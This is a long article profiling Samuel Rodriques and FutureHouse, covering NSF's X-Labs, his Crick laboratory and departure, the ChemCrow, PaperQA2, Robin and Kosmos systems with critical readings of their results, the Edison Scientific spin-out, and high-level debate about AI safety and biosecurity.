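NSF originally expected to select teams in the first half of 2026. By that summer, it intended to start the planning stage in December, and officials had not yet written the criteria for passing it, according to R&D World's *NSF's $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility but leaves key questions unanswered*. In late November, NSF was still adding topics and scheduling introductory webinars, and its page for the initiative named no selected teams.

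X-Labs may also favour different projects from those Rodriques had in mind. NSF wants teams to go beyond publications and datasets and build "commercially viable platforms ready for private investment". Rodriques told FAS that a federal FRO programme would add most by supporting work that is far from the market or produces open-source tools and other public goods. Several of Convergent's best results, including EvE Bio's dataset and Lean, fit his description better than NSF's.

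Critics of X-Labs object mainly to how NSF might fund it, not to the concept itself. NSF could pay for X-Labs by cutting its existing directorates' budgets by as much as 30%, according to Physics World's *National Science Foundation's X-Labs initiative draws fire as 'terrible idea'*. The headline quotes Neal Lane, a former NSF director, who accused the Trump administration of trying to cut as much basic research as possible to fund an experimental programme.

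Correa replied that X-Labs takes up about 2% of NSF's research budget, and that the money comes only from the directorate that runs it. The programme's average cost of $150 million a year looks too small to explain a 30% cut across the agency. But this does not address Lane's broader objection that the administration is turning NSF away from basic research. Correa acknowledged a separate argument by Pierre Azoulay of MIT, who doubts that government funding is the right way to expand independent laboratories. Watney, who supports the programme, told Zhang that grants this large make it more important to pick the right team, and that a true experiment needs some way to fail.

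### The laboratory at the Crick

After his doctorate, Rodriques was an entrepreneur in residence at Petri, a biotechnology accelerator in Boston. According to the website of his later laboratory, the Applied Biotechnology Laboratory, he founded several medical device companies, most recently while at Petri. The website does not name the companies.

In 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, Rodriques accepted a job running a laboratory as a group leader at the Francis Crick Institute, a biomedical research centre in London. He had decided to become an academic only if he could avoid grant applications, teaching and a tenure deadline, and he recalled in *Why I Left European Science* (2025) that the Crick met all three conditions. It offered early-career group leaders nearly $1 million a year in core support for staff, reagents and shared facilities, plus a generous equipment budget. The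 core support would give a single laboratory almost $3 million over three years, about a fifth of the sample budget for an FRO.

The Applied Biotechnology Laboratory opened in January 2021. Much of its research continued Rodriques's work at MIT. Some members, including a graduate student and a clinical fellow from other Crick laboratories, worked on Slide-seq. Others worked on connectomics or on RNA timestamps, the method for recording when a cell was active. The laboratory also studied programmable viruses, a newer subject. Its website listed the projects of eight other members as not yet public.

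### Why he left

Rodriques published his essay on leaving on April 11, 2025, four days after his last day at the Crick. He wrote that the institute had kept its promises, and he praised its director, Paul Nurse, for attracting talented group leaders and building a "can-do" executive team that supported Rodriques whenever he needed something. He complained about slow procedures and a culture that, in his view, penalised ambition.

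About six months after he started, he argued at a meeting for a large screening platform like those at the Broad Institute. Afterwards another group leader told him he had a lot of "that American energy" and added, "Stay here for three years, and we'll beat it out of you." He took it as a sardonic joke but later saw her point.

In another story, he brought samples to the Crick's sequencing facility on a Friday afternoon. The person responsible was on leave, so staff would not process his request until the week after next, and would then arrange a meeting to discuss it. They would not let him use a small sequencing machine that was idle. Health and safety inspectors once came to his laboratory because he had stacked two ovens, which were designed to be stacked, without filing a risk assessment.

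Recruitment troubled Rodriques most. Promising students and postdoctoral researchers kept turning down his offers and going to San Francisco or Boston, usually because they wanted to be near more people doing similar work. His thesis had described different problems. The Crick had freed him from grant applications, but its funding could not give London as many potential collaborators as those cities had.

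The essay is one person's account, and a few incidents at one institute cannot support its broad claims about European science. When he wrote the essay, Rodriques was also running an American organisation that recruits scientists. His verdict on Britain was mixed. He called for much more funding for the Crick and other leading British institutions, and he praised the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government funder, for moving quickly and supporting unusual research, including FROs. ARIA had worked with Convergent on an open call for FRO ideas, which drew nearly 100 applications and led to a six-month residency for five founding teams.

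By his own account, Rodriques took about a year to realise he would not stay in Britain, and another year and a half to found FutureHouse. He moved to San Francisco in the second half of 2023 but remained a group leader at the Crick until April 7, 2025. For more than a year he held an academic post while running a research nonprofit, which his 2019 rules would have forbidden the leader of an FRO to do.

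## Founding FutureHouse with Andrew White

FutureHouse grew out of Rodriques's worry during his doctorate that nobody has time to read all the literature on the brain. He told Winn that even people who could read it all would not be able to assemble it into a comprehensive theory.

Faster experiments made this problem worse. Biologists could now test tens or hundreds of thousands of hypotheses at once, as Rodriques wrote in *Announcing FutureHouse* (2023), but no scientist had time to devise that many or to read the thousands of biology papers published each day.

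Rodriques saw language models as a way forward because he considered natural language "the real language of science". He thought the models other groups were training on DNA and protein sequences were powerful, but scientists record discoveries, form hypotheses and reason in words. In Duoto's *Meet the Humans Building AI Scientists*, an interview from March 2025, he added that older AI methods work well where the possibilities are well defined, as with chemical concentrations. He expected language models to do much better with hypotheses, which can be about anything.

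Scientists' papers don't contain everything they know. Rodriques told Duoto that an AI Scientist as capable as a human would need data on how people do science, including recordings of how they talk about it, and that almost no such data existed. He had also written that the biomedical literature is unreliable, both in what it reports and in what it leaves out.

Accounts differ on when he had the idea. According to Winn, he saw a path to AI systems that produce scientific insights when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. He told Duoto that he was thinking about an AI Scientist "a little bit before ChatGPT came out in September 2022". September may be when he had the idea, or he may have misremembered the release date. Both accounts could be true if he had the idea first and saw that it was practical once ChatGPT came out.

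### White and ChemCrow

Around the time of ChatGPT's release, Rodriques met Andrew White, a computational chemist at the University of Rochester. White had early access to OpenAI's then-unreleased GPT-4, and from about October 2022 he was red-teaming it, or probing it for harmful behaviour. He noticed that it became much more accurate when he connected it to other software. White compared language models to crows, which use tools to solve puzzles, while critics called them "stochastic parrots" that only repeat their training data. Many FutureHouse systems have crow names.

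The first of these was ChemCrow, which White built with researchers at the Swiss university EPFL and at IBM before FutureHouse launched. Rodriques was not an author of the paper. In *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, Bran, Cox and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a list of 18 tools, including literature search, a reaction planner and a connection to IBM's robotic chemistry laboratory. The model writes out reasoning about the task, names a tool and its input, and stops. A program runs the tool and returns the result, and the model continues until it has an answer.

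ChemCrow planned and ran the synthesis of an insect repellent and three known catalysts. It also helped find a new chromophore, a molecule that absorbs light of a particular colour. The team's target was absorption at 369 nanometres, and they measured it at 336.

Expert chemists preferred ChemCrow's answers to those of GPT-4 without tools, especially on harder tasks. When the team had GPT-4 judge the answers, it rated those produced without tools higher, because they were fluent and looked complete, although they contained more errors.

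### The launch

FutureHouse launched on November 1, 2023, with backing from former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Its ten-year mission was to build "semi-autonomous AIs for scientific research", starting with biology. Rodriques hoped they would let every scientist perform 10 or 100 times as many experiments and analyses.

He believed engineers could already build all the key components of an AI Scientist, but only with help from working scientists. Science lacks the rules and the way to win that give a program a clear signal to learn from in games like Go. FutureHouse therefore set up its own wet lab, where researchers would use the AI systems to pursue real discoveries and find out where the systems helped.

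To measure progress, FutureHouse kept a "Challenge Book" of tasks that an AI Scientist should be able to do. One of the easier ones was to design primers, short pieces of DNA used in copying a gene, for a routine cloning job. A harder one was to explain why one cell in a dataset did not group with the others. Rodriques wrote that existing AI systems could not complete even the simplest tasks, but that ChemCrow and similar work made it obvious that future systems soon would.

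The first board members he named were Marblestone, the science policy expert Tom Kalil, and Tony Kulesa, who had worked with him on FutureHouse "since the very beginning". White was joining as Head of Science while on academic leave from his university, according to the University of Rochester's *Faculty Member is Helping Former Google CEO* (2023).

The announcement did not call anyone a founder. FutureHouse now says Rodriques and White founded it, and Winn also says they started it together. Kulesa is usually described as a founding board member, although Rodriques says Kulesa was there from the start.

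### How FutureHouse differs from an FRO

Rodriques told Duoto that FutureHouse was "very much an FRO" in one sense, because its project was too large for academia and unsuited to a company. But he and his colleagues had written some of the FRO rules to appeal to certain funders, and those rules did not fit FutureHouse.

| | Standard FRO | FutureHouse |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Nonprofit | Nonprofit |
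| Time limit | About five years | Ten-year mission, with no five-year limit on funding |
| Targets | Milestones agreed at the start | Challenge Book, with no fixed milestones |
| Leaders' academic posts | None, under the 2019 rules | Rodriques at the Crick until April 2025; White on leave from Rochester at launch |
| Commercial use | Companies take over the technology | Edison Scientific, a spin-out led by Rodriques |

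Rodriques said that an AI Scientist was "a new and nebulous idea" when FutureHouse started, so the team could not write clear milestones. This gave them room to change direction, but it also left FutureHouse without the numerical targets he had wanted an FRO's board to use to monitor progress. In the same interview, White proposed the looser measure of judging FutureHouse over five years by its novel discoveries.

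### The forecast and the results

In *Announcing Edison Scientific* (2025), Rodriques and White recalled that when they launched FutureHouse, they expected to need ten years to build agents that could do research even semi-autonomously. After two years, they thought the AI Scientist they had imagined was "immediately within reach". Most of the evidence for that claim comes from three systems.

**PaperQA2** searches the scientific literature and answers questions about it. Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024), in *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*, tested it on 248 multiple-choice questions about obscure findings in recent papers. Nine people who had or were studying for a PhD answered subsets of the questions, with about a week to work, full internet access and payment for doing well. PaperQA2 was right on 85.2% of the questions it answered, compared with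 73.8% for the people. But it declined to answer 21.9% of the questions, so its share of correct answers overall was about

0.852 × (1 − 0.219) ≈ 0.67

or 66.0% by the team's measurement. The people scored 67.7%, which was not significantly different. "Superhuman" was therefore true of how often its answers were right, but not of how many questions it got right. By March 2025, White told Duoto, newer models scored 90%, though he compared the test to trivia.

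**Robin** combines literature search with data analysis to look for new uses for existing drugs. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) applied it to dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Robin proposed treating the disease by helping cells at the back of the eye engulf and digest debris, and suggested 30 drugs to try. A language model ranked them, though ChemCrow's tests had shown that language models used as judges can prefer fluent but wrong answers. Researchers tested the top five candidates, and Robin used the results to propose more drugs. The best was ripasudil, a glaucoma drug approved in Japan.

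Robin's analysis found that ripasudil increased the engulfing of debris 7.5-fold, while a human analysis found a 1.75-fold increase. People also ran the experiments, replaced the test material that Robin had suggested, and wrote the prompts for its data analysis. The idea had some precedent, since one paper in Robin's search had already shown that a related drug helped these cells engulf debris.

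*Nature* published a revised version of the 2025 preprint in May 2026. Its abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Robin (it’s happening)* (2026), describes "promising therapeutic candidates" rather than the preprint's "novel treatment". The team had added tests in cells derived directly from human tissue and a second candidate, KL001, according to an update to Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues' *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (2025). Nature Asia noted that any treatment would still need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

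**Kosmos** analyses a dataset for up to 12 hours without human help. Many agents work in parallel and share their findings in a common record, which the system uses to choose its next tasks. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) asked experts to check 102 statements from three of the system's reports, and the experts found 79.4% to be accurate. Accuracy was 85.5% for data analysis and 82.1% for statements from the literature, but only 57.9% for interpretations that combined the two. These interpretations matter most for an AI Scientist because they contain its new conclusions. FutureHouse's website says that about 80% of Kosmos's "findings" are accurate, which obscures the lower accuracy of its interpretations.

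The website also says that Kosmos does six months of research in a day. That figure comes from seven estimates by academic groups working with the developers, which averaged 6.14 months. The team's own calculation gave a lower number. An average run reads 1,500 papers and performs 166 analyses, and the team assumed that an expert would need 15 minutes for each paper and two hours for each analysis, working 174 hours a month:

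(1,500 × 0.25 + 166 × 2) ÷ 174 ≈ 4.1 months

This measures how much work Kosmos does, not how much of it is useful. A human expert might reach the same finding after reading far fewer papers.

*When AI Does Science* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2025) independently tested three of Kosmos's hypotheses about radiation biology by comparing the genes Kosmos had chosen with random ones, and found mixed results.

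- Kosmos proposed that five DNA-repair genes predict how strongly cells respond to radiation. About 76% of random five-gene sets did at least as well, so the authors rejected the hypothesis.
- It named two genes as predictors of the response in breast cancer cells. One was no better than chance, but only 0.39% of random genes matched the other, CDO1.
- It proposed a set of 12 genes to predict the return of prostate cancer. Only about 2% of random sets did as well on one measure, but about 37% did on another.

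The paper reported one success, one failure and one uncertain result. Three hypotheses are too few to estimate an error rate, and the tests used the same datasets as Kosmos. But the results show that Kosmos can present a chance pattern as a discovery. Edison has since rebuilt Kosmos to rely more on writing its own code, so these results may not apply to the current version.

Robin achieved semi-autonomous research in less than two years, sooner than the founders had forecast. White defines an AI Scientist as a system that takes a general direction and produces experimental results, analysis and a paper describing a novel discovery that could pass peer review. But according to FutureHouse's *What is an AI Scientist?*, no system has fully met that standard, "including ours".

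### Edison Scientific

In March 2025, Rodriques told Duoto that FutureHouse was a nonprofit because he did not want commercial pressure to affect the quality of its technology. He added that he expected demand to eventually require a for-profit spin-out. FutureHouse opened its agents to the public that May, and on November 5 he and White launched the company Edison Scientific.

They wrote that users had inundated them with requests for more access, and that senior executives at six of the ten largest drug companies had shown interest. They thought that building a product and supporting customers was not a good use of charitable money, and that a company could raise far more capital. Edison would keep a generous free tier, while FutureHouse would continue basic research. In December, Edison raised $70 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *Edison Scientific raises $70M to build autonomous AI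 scientists for research* (2025).

Rodriques and White planned to run both organisations "for the time being", with "strict controls" to prevent self-dealing and manage conflicts of interest. They did not say what the controls were or who would enforce them.

FutureHouse and Edison Scientific still have close ties. Rodriques is chief executive of both, according to Edison Scientific. White is Edison's chief technology officer, and several scientists who led work on PaperQA2, Robin and Kosmos also hold senior posts there. Kulesa is Edison's head of sales and marketing strategy and a partner at Pillar VC, one of its investors. Jessica Wu leads operations and research programmes at the nonprofit FutureHouse. FutureHouse describes the two organisations as independent, with separate governance, but they share an office.

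The AI systems FutureHouse developed are now part of Edison's platform, and FutureHouse's main programme is now a fellowship that gives early-career scientists access to AI tools and academic advisers. Eric and Wendy Schmidt made FutureHouse's first two years possible, and it has since received support from Open Philanthropy, the US National Science Foundation and the AI Safety Institute, among others.

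Edison moved further into drug development in June 2026, when it announced a partnership with the investment firm Population Health Partners to create biotechnology companies, starting with work on a drug already in clinical trials (Edison Scientific, 2026). At FutureHouse's launch, Rodriques had said that a nonprofit would be free to ignore short-term, valuable targets such as drugs.

### Claims about safety

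Rodriques wrote in 2023 that an AI Scientist would be a key step towards "more capable and better-aligned general intelligences". An aligned AI system pursues the aims its developers intend. He argued that scientific reasoning, which involves forming and updating a model of the world, is essential to human thought, and that biology is a good test because so much of it is unknown.

This is a reason to expect a more capable system, but not a better-aligned one, since a system could predict experiments accurately and still pursue harmful aims. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has a more direct argument for a link between science and safety. His "Scientist AI" would explain and predict without having goals of its own. Kosmos is not that kind of system, because it pursues an objective for hours and chooses its own tasks along the way. According to 80,000 Hours, which interviewed Bengio in April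 2026, critics also doubt that his approach would be as sound in practice or arrive in time to matter. Kosmos does cite code or a paper for every statement, which helps people check its work but does not ensure that its aims are good.

Rodriques also claimed that nonprofit status gave FutureHouse "a unique ability to prioritize responsible use of AI", so that it could speed up science without helping people who want to cause harm. That claim is harder to defend now that a for-profit company runs the technology. The controls announced with Edison concern money, and the announcement did not mention misuse. Even as a nonprofit, FutureHouse published Robin's code, which anyone can now modify.

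The founders could reply that safeguards do not depend on legal form. ChemCrow, for example, stops if a user asks about a known controlled chemical. In July 2026, White, Skarlinski and Hinks wrote in *Announcing Edison Advances* that they wanted to learn what mistakes AI scientists make and how to make them "secure and safe for broad use", but they did not describe any specific tests or restrictions. On its fellowship page, FutureHouse raises a different concern, that the most powerful AI could stay "concentrated in too few hands". Wider access would reduce that concentration but could make misuse harder to prevent.

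On biological weapons, Rodriques told Duoto that some people wrongly assume FutureHouse's work is dangerous. He stressed that in biology "you have to bring things into the world", so a harmful idea is not enough. But he acknowledged that the ability to manipulate biology to cure disease could be used to create something very dangerous, and said FutureHouse thinks about this a lot.

AI may be making that physical step easier. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told 80,000 Hours that scientists had used AI to design new genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They built the viruses, and many of them worked. These viruses do not infect people, and experts made them, but Moulange also argues that a lack of hands-on knowledge is no longer a dependable barrier. Rodriques's plans could weaken that barrier further. He told Duoto that he wanted AI-guided,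 general-purpose robots to eventually carry out experiments, and ChemCrow had already run reactions in a robotic laboratory.

His emphasis on the physical step still has some support. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, GovAI, a research organisation, recommends mandatory screening of DNA orders, which it says may hold up better against powerful coding agents than training models to refuse requests. But GovAI wants screening in addition to safeguards on AI models. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), a RAND report from August 2026 likewise called AI-enabled bioweapons a potentially catastrophic risk, but one that is manageable if governments, scientists, public health bodies and technology companies develop suitable safeguards.
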